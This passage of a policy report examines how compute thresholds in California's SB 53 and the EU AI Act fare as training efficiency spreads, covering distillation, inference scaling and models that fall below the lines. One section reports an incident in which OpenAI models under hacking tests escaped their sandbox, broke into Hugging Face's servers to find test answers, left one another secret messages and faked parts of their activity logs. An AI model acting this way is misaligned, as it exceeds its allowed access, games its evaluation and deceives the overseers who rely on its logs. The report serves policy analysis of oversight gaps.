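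Open weights also help defenders. A bank or hospital can use them to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to another company, and Amazon says one reason for releasing Ergo is that customers want to run models on their own hardware. But attackers get the same model, so defenders come out ahead only if they can find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. That is easier for a cloud provider than for a hospital with old equipment. When a closed model has the capability first, its developer can give defenders a head start. Open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, which gives developers time to do this, and an open release at the frontier would eliminate that lag.

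### What a causal estimate would need

Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of how much open releases shorten the lag. Comparing how quickly followers adopt published and secret methods would not provide one. Suppose they adopt published methods after 8 months and secret ones after 14. Publication might account for the six-month difference, but so could developers choosing to publish methods that are easy to copy and hide those that are harder. Followers might also be about to discover a method anyway, as several were with reasoning training.

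A better study would compare similar methods that became public at different times for reasons unrelated to their value, such as an accidental leak or a company-wide rule that delays all papers by six months. The researchers would need to know when each developer, including the closed laboratories, first used the method internally and how much compute each had. They would also need to separate the effects of weights and reports, which developers often publish on the same day. Without such data, the R1 case suggests only that openness mattered little for the first few followers, who already had the staff and chips, and probably a lot for those who came later.

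### Whose compute counts when a model is reused?

If a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained, a law based on compute has to specify whether the original training counts. The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 applies to the combined compute of the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore become a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning.

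It is less clear that the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a frontier developer. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks the statute seems to count the base model's compute, and worries that Airbnb could therefore fall under the law for adapting a Qwen model for customer service. But if the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight. The statute's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that spent 10^22 operations on fine-tuning could argue that it has modified a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

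Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He points out that Alibaba doesn't disclose Qwen's training compute, so neither a company building on it nor a regulator would know the total. They can often estimate it if the number of training tokens is public. The problem is not yet urgent for most open models. For example, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute is about a tenth of California's threshold.

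The European Commission's one-third rule instead compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which avoids much of the tracing problem. The rule protects small companies, but it assumes that a modification using little compute makes little difference.

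Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a lower cutoff of 15 percent for American rules, above which fine-tuning would count toward the threshold. They derive it from the Chinchilla scaling data, in which loss falls roughly as C^−0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1 percent, so they look for the extra compute that would lower it by 2 percent:

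0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

A 14.4 percent increase is enough, and they round this figure up. The calculation treats fine-tuning as additional pre-training, but developers choose fine-tuning data because it has a larger effect per operation.

If another company had made R1 from V3's weights, it would have used about 5 percent of V3's chip-hours, well below both cutoffs, yet R1 would have scored roughly double V3's 39.2 percent on AIME. The distilled Qwen model used far fewer chip-hours still. California's rule avoids this error by counting cumulative compute, but both models total only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

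Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that, for distillation and similar techniques, a regulator could either cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold for reused models by up to a factor of ten, to as low as 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The first option would cover a small distilled model sold by a developer that keeps its huge teacher private. It would not cover the distilled Qwen model, because its teacher, R1, was itself below 10^25. The second option would cover the Qwen model, at least in the EU. The Commission has since taken the opposite approach and lets developers exclude the compute used to train a parent model.

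The factor of ten has a weak basis. It draws partly on the sizes of distilled models rather than their training compute, and partly on experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, one of which needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. A chart of distilled language models in the same source shows a saving of 60 percent, or a factor of 2.5. The source also cites a 50-fold saving for another model, so a single discount would be too large for some models and too small for others. A regulator would also have to decide how much distillation makes a model "reused", because every developer that trains on recent web text, as DeepSeek did for V3, probably has some answers by other companies' models in its data.

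## What happens to a fixed threshold as efficiency spreads?

As training methods improve, smaller developers can reach capabilities that once only the largest could, while the largest go on to new ones. A fixed threshold can therefore become too high to catch every model with the capabilities it was meant to cover, or too low to single out the most capable models. How soon this happens depends on how fast methods improve and how long the improvements take to reach other developers.

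### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe these changes with two functions. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a budget of b operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts that budget into performance p, such as a model's loss:

b = f_h(i)

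p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a dollar buys more operations and each operation achieves more. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model (the performance effect).

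An example with invented budgets shows how the two effects interact. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubles about every two years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute per dollar grows 4.2-fold a year. Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $300 million today. A company that spends $100 million per model can reach that capability in 9 months, a company that spends $10 million in 28 months, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in about seven years. But by the time the smaller company reaches it, the larger one can train a model with ten times as much effective compute as the capability requires. The larger company keeps that tenfold advantage as long as neither changes its spending, so it will also reach the next capability first.

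In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wider spread the "critical period". In the example, the smaller company follows after 19 months. A government can use that time to prepare defenses if the leader tests for the capability and reports it. The performance effect is also why, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a policy aimed only at the most capable models of the day may need to cover only the largest users of compute.

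### What changes the leaders' advantage

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending is constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is true. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than others, and some design their own chips, which widens the gap. Secrecy about new methods also widens it, although followers' published reports now partly offset this.

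Released or stolen weights narrow the gap, as do rapidly diminishing returns and ceilings on performance. For example, classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a thousand times more compute would bring no noticeable improvement.

When a dangerous capability has a ceiling, the size of the leaders' advantage can matter less. If a model can already design a working toxin, a better model may not add much to the danger. The performance effect keeps leaders ahead, and Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use their better models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They doubt that this will work in every field, since even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

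### How long a capability stays above a threshold

Only better algorithms reduce the number of operations a capability requires, so the time it takes a capability to fall below a compute threshold depends on f_a alone.

Suppose a capability first took C operations, which is more than the threshold T, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a leader with the latest methods needs C / g^t operations. The leader reaches the threshold when this equals T:

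t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

A follower with a technique lag of L years uses the methods the leader had L years ago, so it needs C / g^(t − L) operations. Setting this equal to T gives the same time plus the lag:

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g) + L

For a capability that first took 10^26 operations and the EU threshold of 10^25, ln(C / T) is ln 10, or 2.30. The table uses three rates from the range of published estimates and assumes a follower six months behind.

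| Efficiency gain per year | Leader reaches 10^25 after | Follower reaches 10^25 after | What the follower needs when the leader reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 31 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 10× | 12 months | 18 months | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 12.7 months | 7.7 × 10^25 |

When efficiency improves 3× a year, the lag extends the wait by about a quarter. At 60× a year, the lag nearly doubles the wait, so keeping methods secret does more to preserve a threshold when progress is fast.

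The higher rates are catch-up rates, so the first developer to get below the threshold may well be a follower, possibly one that trained on the leader's outputs. The extra six months then apply to developers who trail that follower. At the central catch-up estimates of 10× to 20× a year, the compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in 9 to 12 months. This timing is very uncertain, and Anson Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year would give anywhere from 7 to 40 months.

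Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips a training run needs. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

How long a threshold covers a capability depends as much on the compute the capability first required as on how fast efficiency improves. A capability that first takes 2 × 10^25 operations falls to the EU threshold within 8 months if efficiency improves 3× a year, and within 4 months at 10×. A capability that first takes just over 10^26 falls below the threshold in the American state laws almost as soon as anyone improves efficiency, but stays above the EU threshold for another year or two.

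These are the dates by which a developer could train such a model below the threshold, but developers may choose not to. Those that can afford more compute usually use an efficiency gain to train a better model rather than to reproduce an old one more cheaply. The first such models trained below the threshold are therefore likely to come from developers that have limited budgets or want to avoid the rules.

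### Why small developers gain less

The formula applies one rate to training runs of every size, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that small runs benefit much less from new methods. Their 3,360-fold efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 applies to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, while a run of 10^16 gained only about 20-fold. These gains average 2.1× and 1.3× a year over the eleven years. A tenfold gain would take about three years at the higher rate and eight and a half at the lower one.

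The legal thresholds are far above both sizes. To see how scale dependence could matter near them, suppose that a new method's advantage over the old one grows as the transformer's did, by a factor of 2.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that 10^25 operations with the new method achieve what used to take 10^26.

| Compute used with the new method | Efficiency multiplier | Compute the old method would need |
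|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 | 10^26 |
| 10^24 | 4.7 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 10^23 | 2.2 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| 10^22 | 1.0 | 10^22 |

A university group training with 10^22 operations would gain nothing from the method and would see no evidence in its own tests that it works, while a company training just below the EU threshold would get the full tenfold gain. Scale dependence would therefore slow the spread of a capability to academics and hobbyists, but it would barely delay the first well-funded company to reach that capability with fewer than 10^25 operations.

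There is little evidence for this pattern at the scale of the thresholds, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from much smaller runs. Ho and colleagues thought compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 than at 10^21, but they had too few models to test this and assumed a single rate.

### Covering the wrong models

Over time, a fixed threshold comes to cover models far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models (state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) will pass 10^26 operations. The first in its data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gives 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gives 528.

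In the median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. After five years, a run the size of early 2025's largest would use about one two-thousandth as much compute as the largest run at that time. Only 11 of the models released in 2030 would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Most of the 235 models would by then be far behind the frontier in compute.

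The real number could be higher or lower. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything trained from it as one model, and leaves out models that don't meet its criteria for notability. A regulator that counted each version separately would have many more models to deal with. But the number could also be lower, because the projection extends a trend that has since become less regular. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it did to train GPT-4.5.

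While the threshold takes in more old-fashioned models, more capable ones can appear below it. Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10^26 operations in 2024 and a legislature sets its threshold at that number. Efficiency then improves threefold a year and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year. In 2026, the leader and two smaller companies each train a model:

| Developer | Training compute | Methods from | Effective compute at 2024 levels | Above the threshold? |
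|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2026 | 1.4 × 10^28 | Yes |
| Company A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Company B | 8 × 10^25 | 2026 | 7.2 × 10^26 | No |

The law covers Company A's model, which has less than 1 percent of the leader's effective compute. It does not cover Company B's model, which has six times as much effective compute as A's and seven times as much as the 2024 model the legislature had in mind.

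If the law is meant to monitor the frontier, it should exclude Company A, and Company B is probably too far behind to matter. If it is meant to cover every model as dangerous as the best of 2024, it should cover both companies, but it misses B. Changing the threshold would correct one of these errors, including A or missing B, but make the other more common.

Faster spread of new methods reduces one of the two errors and increases the other. Company A's model ranks above B's in compute but below it in capability only because A is using methods that are two years old. If everyone adopted new methods at once, training compute would be a fairly good guide to how the models of a given year rank in capability, and a regulator could still find the frontier by looking for the largest runs. But faster spread would also let more developers build a 2024-level model below the threshold sooner.

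### Computation at the time of use

The crossing-time formula leaves out inference, the computation done when a model is used. A user can often get better results by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging frontier-AI code, and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

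Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this matters. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The factor of 0.7 is rough. Ord cites research that puts it between 0.5 and 1, which would make the equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 operations. Ansari gives a similar illustration, in which extra inference cuts the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. By Ord's rule, that would take about 700 times the usual inference.

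The user pays for this extra compute with every answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from a dense model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10^18, and half a million such answers would use as much compute as a training run of 10^24 operations. Someone with a few hard problems to solve could afford this, but a company with millions of users could not afford it for every question. A model below the threshold might therefore find a serious flaw in one chosen program long before anyone could afford to use that much compute on each of thousands of programs.

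Extra inference helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, but developers have been raising that limit quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

In cyber tests, AISI found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens a model could use, so small gains on hard tasks need exponentially larger budgets. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's tests on seven benchmarks showed that newer models benefit more from large budgets, and that success rates rose by up to 25 percent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores at a fixed budget may increasingly understate models' capabilities as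 they advance. A regulator that tested models on a small budget could therefore miss some of the same capabilities as one that counted only training operations.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, the same form as Ord's rule. Ord thinks such a measure would make an awkward legal threshold because it would depend partly on how people use a model. A threshold based on training compute leaves out less inference when a developer uses inference during training, for example to generate private synthetic data, because that compute counts toward the EU total.

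### When would compute-based oversight stop working?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks what would make that threat fatal to a regime much stricter than any now in force. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and restrict research into better methods.

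The regime follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the 10^24 limit to keep improving, so they would restrict research as well.

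Barnett argues that training thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett gives the example that control would become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics chip (GPU). He gives no date for this. He writes that there are no clear "points of no return" and recommends acting early.

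The crossing-time formula can give rough dates if we assume a starting point. The table below is for a capability that would take 10^26 operations with today's methods. The last two rows assume a year of continuous training, one on 16 H100s at half their peak speed and the other on a single gaming GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second.

| The capability becomes trainable with | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
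|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10^24 operations (Scher and colleagues' ban) | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 × 10^23 operations (16 H100s for a year) | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 3.2 × 10^21 operations (one gaming GPU for a year) | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take today, so Barnett is right not to give a date. If it would take 10^28 operations, every entry grows by 4.2, 2.0 or 1.1 years, depending on the rate. The timing also depends on the threshold chosen. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed agreements whose bans start at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a capability that starts above all four levels would fall below the lowest 6.3 years after it fell below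 the highest. At 60× a year, the gap would be 1.7 years.

The table also shows a weakness in the proposal. In a year, a cluster of 16 H100s could perform 25 times as many operations as Scher and colleagues would allow without approval. A run that large would be illegal, but the cluster would be too small to be monitored, so inspectors would have to learn of it some other way, such as from a whistleblower. Developers might also link many small clusters together, which Barnett treats as a separate threat.

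The 60× column shows a catch-up rate, which doesn't fit Barnett's regime. If a ban succeeded, nobody would have the capability, so there would be no leader's model to learn from. Efficiency gains may also slow as training runs shrink. At the 2.1× a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023, training on one gaming GPU would be 14 years away.

The ban itself might slow progress further. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make it harder to discover and use methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. Barnett's earlier catalogue of innovations suggests the effect would be limited, since a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. That supports his view that a lasting ban would need restrictions on research too.

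These dates are all for training a model, and running a finished one takes far less hardware. Epoch AI finds that a single top gaming GPU can run open models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, although the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Barnett accepts that a training ban would do little good once the weights of a dangerous model were public, and he considers such a release almost impossible to reverse. If the pattern Epoch AI describes continued, open releases could let people run a model with a dangerous capability on a gaming GPU years before anyone could train such a model on one.

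Barnett also notes that his measures may not directly apply to rules that rely mainly on legal liability or company reports, as most duties in current American state laws do. Such laws have no obvious point at which they stop working. As efficiency improves, they miss more models with capabilities that only frontier models once had, but they still cover the largest training runs, where most new capabilities should appear first, given the performance effect.

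## Have current thresholds missed models they were meant to cover?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some at the frontier. If so, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track risks from "the very most advanced" systems, so its law seems to have missed models it was meant to cover.

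### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish did not give the total compute for any model. A model at 9 × 10^25 would cross the American threshold with about a tenth more compute, whereas one at 2 × 10^25 would need five times as much. The word "most" is also not very informative, since Anthropic sells small, cheap models alongside its best ones and nobody expected the small ones to be above 10^26. It is surprising, though, that some frontier models are below it.

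McCandlish also didn't explain how Anthropic counts training compute. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but the text archived by AGORA doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data, and distills from an unreleased model that took 3 × 10^26. The total is 8 × 10^25 for pre-training and reinforcement learning alone, 1.1 × 10^26 with the synthetic data, and 4.1 × 10^26 with the teacher as well. The European Commission's guidelines would give the middle figure. Under California's wording, a developer could probably defend the lowest, which is below the state's 10^26 threshold.

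Other figures suggest that training leading models takes far more compute. LifeArchitect.ai estimates 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the largest run would reach about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

McCandlish's statement doesn't strictly contradict these figures, because "most" allows for exceptions and Epoch AI's trend follows only the largest run. But it suggests that the trend is a poor guide to individual models. Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, so Anthropic would not be the first leading developer to release its best model below the current threshold. Even a vague statement from the company that trained the models is better evidence than outsiders' estimates. Anthropic has an interest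 here because it has proposed a threshold of 10^25, though that threshold would bring more of its own models under the law.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold. But SB 53's main duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, cover its frontier models in its safety framework, and report incidents that involve them. For its other models, the law only encourages incident reports. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would trigger none of these duties, however capable it was.

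The public may not have lost much yet, because Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. But a less forthcoming developer could stay silent, and SB 53 gives regulators no easy way to notice. The law's basic transparency report covers details like release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. California learned that frontier models were falling below its compute threshold only because someone at Anthropic chose to mention it.

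### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with their safety filters off when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, a reason that concerns the kind of incident rather than the size of the model.

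The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed cause, but nobody has reported harm on this scale |
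| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes only behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering the sort of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but the agents went on to leave one another secret messages and fake parts of their own activity logs, according to the METR investigation that Mission Local describes. OpenAI could still argue that none of this materially increased catastrophic risk. But Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings,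 so he may not have taken the faked logs into account.

Legislators may not have been told of this possibility either. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception.

Neither the background paper nor the office's reported statements give the models' training compute. KQED reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI stopped publishing training compute years ago. The official record therefore shows that the hack fell outside the definition of an incident, but it doesn't show whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it. If both models were below 10^26, reporting would have been voluntary even under a better definition.

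Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" when the bill passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's data, which show that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 seven months earlier.

According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, provided that the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models soon afterwards, and SB 53 didn't cover those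 either.

The drafters used a broader definition of a critical safety incident in the act's whistleblower section, reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw. There, an incident can involve any foundation model, with no minimum amount of compute, and unauthorized access to a model's weights counts even if it only damages property. So an employee could be legally protected for raising an incident that the company has no duty to report.

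European law did better in this case. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar ones in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. In California, the remaining option was a lawsuit, which the state's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

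### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 includes a process for updating its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and take comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.

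Those last criteria favor compute over capability tests, but outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Until McCandlish spoke, they had no reliable way to tell which Claude models were above it.

The review also has the narrow purpose of making sure that the definition of a frontier model applies to models at the frontier. The department could respond to the Claude problem by recommending a lower threshold. It has no clear instruction to look at models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous, even though the legislature mentioned them in its findings.

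California's register of agency reports showed nothing filed as of August 2026, and no findings on the 10^26 threshold appear to be public. The findings, when published, will only be recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature dropped this and other provisions, including independent audits from 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the amendments.

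Any change to the threshold will therefore be slow. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote or a special route such as emergency powers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, it would normally apply from January 2028. By then, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 8 × 10^24 if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 5.5 × 10^23 if it improves 10× a year.

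Newsom has a separate, more ambitious plan, which came from an executive order he issued in September 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

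Neither of them lists a new compute threshold among the recommendations. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would not need one. The legislature seems unlikely to accept standards that broad, since it wanted to avoid burdening small companies, and at least one of the recommendations already applies only to developers of large systems.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and calls for the state to get enough information on serious incidents. On that view, when the threshold misses a model, the state loses both safety information about the model and evidence that the threshold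 is in the wrong place.

### How many models are above each line?

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. A firm current count is harder to get because leading American developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it. The EU should be the best source, since providers must notify the Commission about each model above 10^25 and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. But there doesn't seem to be a public tally of the notifications yet. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register.

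Epoch AI's median forecast was that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* used the same forecast to warn clients that few models met California's definition but many more soon would.

The forecast was probably too high, but that is hard to confirm without totals from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic should have accounted for many of those 30 models, and both seem to have released frontier models below the threshold.

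The models with usable estimates show both kinds of error. The training compute estimates for Grok 3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Epoch AI, and those for Llama and R1 are derived from published details. GPT-4's estimated training compute is about a fifth of the American threshold.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
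| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | No |

Grok 3 is above the American compute threshold and GPT-5 is apparently below it, although GPT-5 is clearly the better model. The same thing happens at the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above it and well behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, is 3 percent below it. That gap is well within the Commission's error margin, so DeepSeek could in good faith put V4 Pro on either side of the threshold.

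Covering old models has probably created little work so far. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so it requires little for a model that has been on sale for two years unless something goes wrong. Its revenue test also spares small companies the heavier duties, and EU providers can contest the presumption. Missing a capable model is the more serious error, because no duty then applies to it.

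### Spread, private efficiency or drafting?

If rivals use 10^27 operations for their best models and Anthropic matches their performance with just under 10^26, Anthropic is more than ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves 3× to 10× a year, a tenfold advantage equals 12 to 25 months of shared progress. A private lead that long is hard to believe, because Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 six weeks after its release. Mertens and colleagues found Anthropic and OpenAI about equally efficient, though with very wide margins of error and on older models.

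Reasoning training is a more plausible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that it cut the pre-training compute needed roughly tenfold, enough to bring a model from 10^27 FLOP down to 10^26. Six other developers had it within six months of OpenAI. The threshold therefore probably missed Claude mostly because of efficiency gains that spread among the leading developers, and partly because of Anthropic's own methods. Compute totals for each model could easily change this conclusion.

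They might show, for example, that Anthropic distilled some of its released models from a much larger private one. The threshold would then have missed those models largely because of SB 53's wording, which doesn't clearly count a teacher's compute. The teacher would still be a frontier model, and Anthropic would have to send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using it internally.

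V4 Pro's position below the EU threshold is probably due more to methods that spread between developers. Most of the innovations that Barnett catalogued in its predecessor, V3, came from outside DeepSeek, as did V4's optimizer, Muon. DeepSeek's own techniques also helped, and distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have too, if those companies' accusations are right.

Grok 3 is above the US threshold partly because xAI used compute inefficiently, as Anthropic showed by matching Grok 3 with far less compute about a week later. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above the EU threshold because they were near the frontier when they were released and the threshold hasn't changed since.

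Algorithmic efficiency has not been shown to have played a part in the Hugging Face case. As the Office of Emergency Services read the rules, the hack was not the kind of incident that has to be reported, so a compute threshold of 10^25, or even 10^20, would not have made it reportable.

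## Should thresholds be moved, indexed or replaced?

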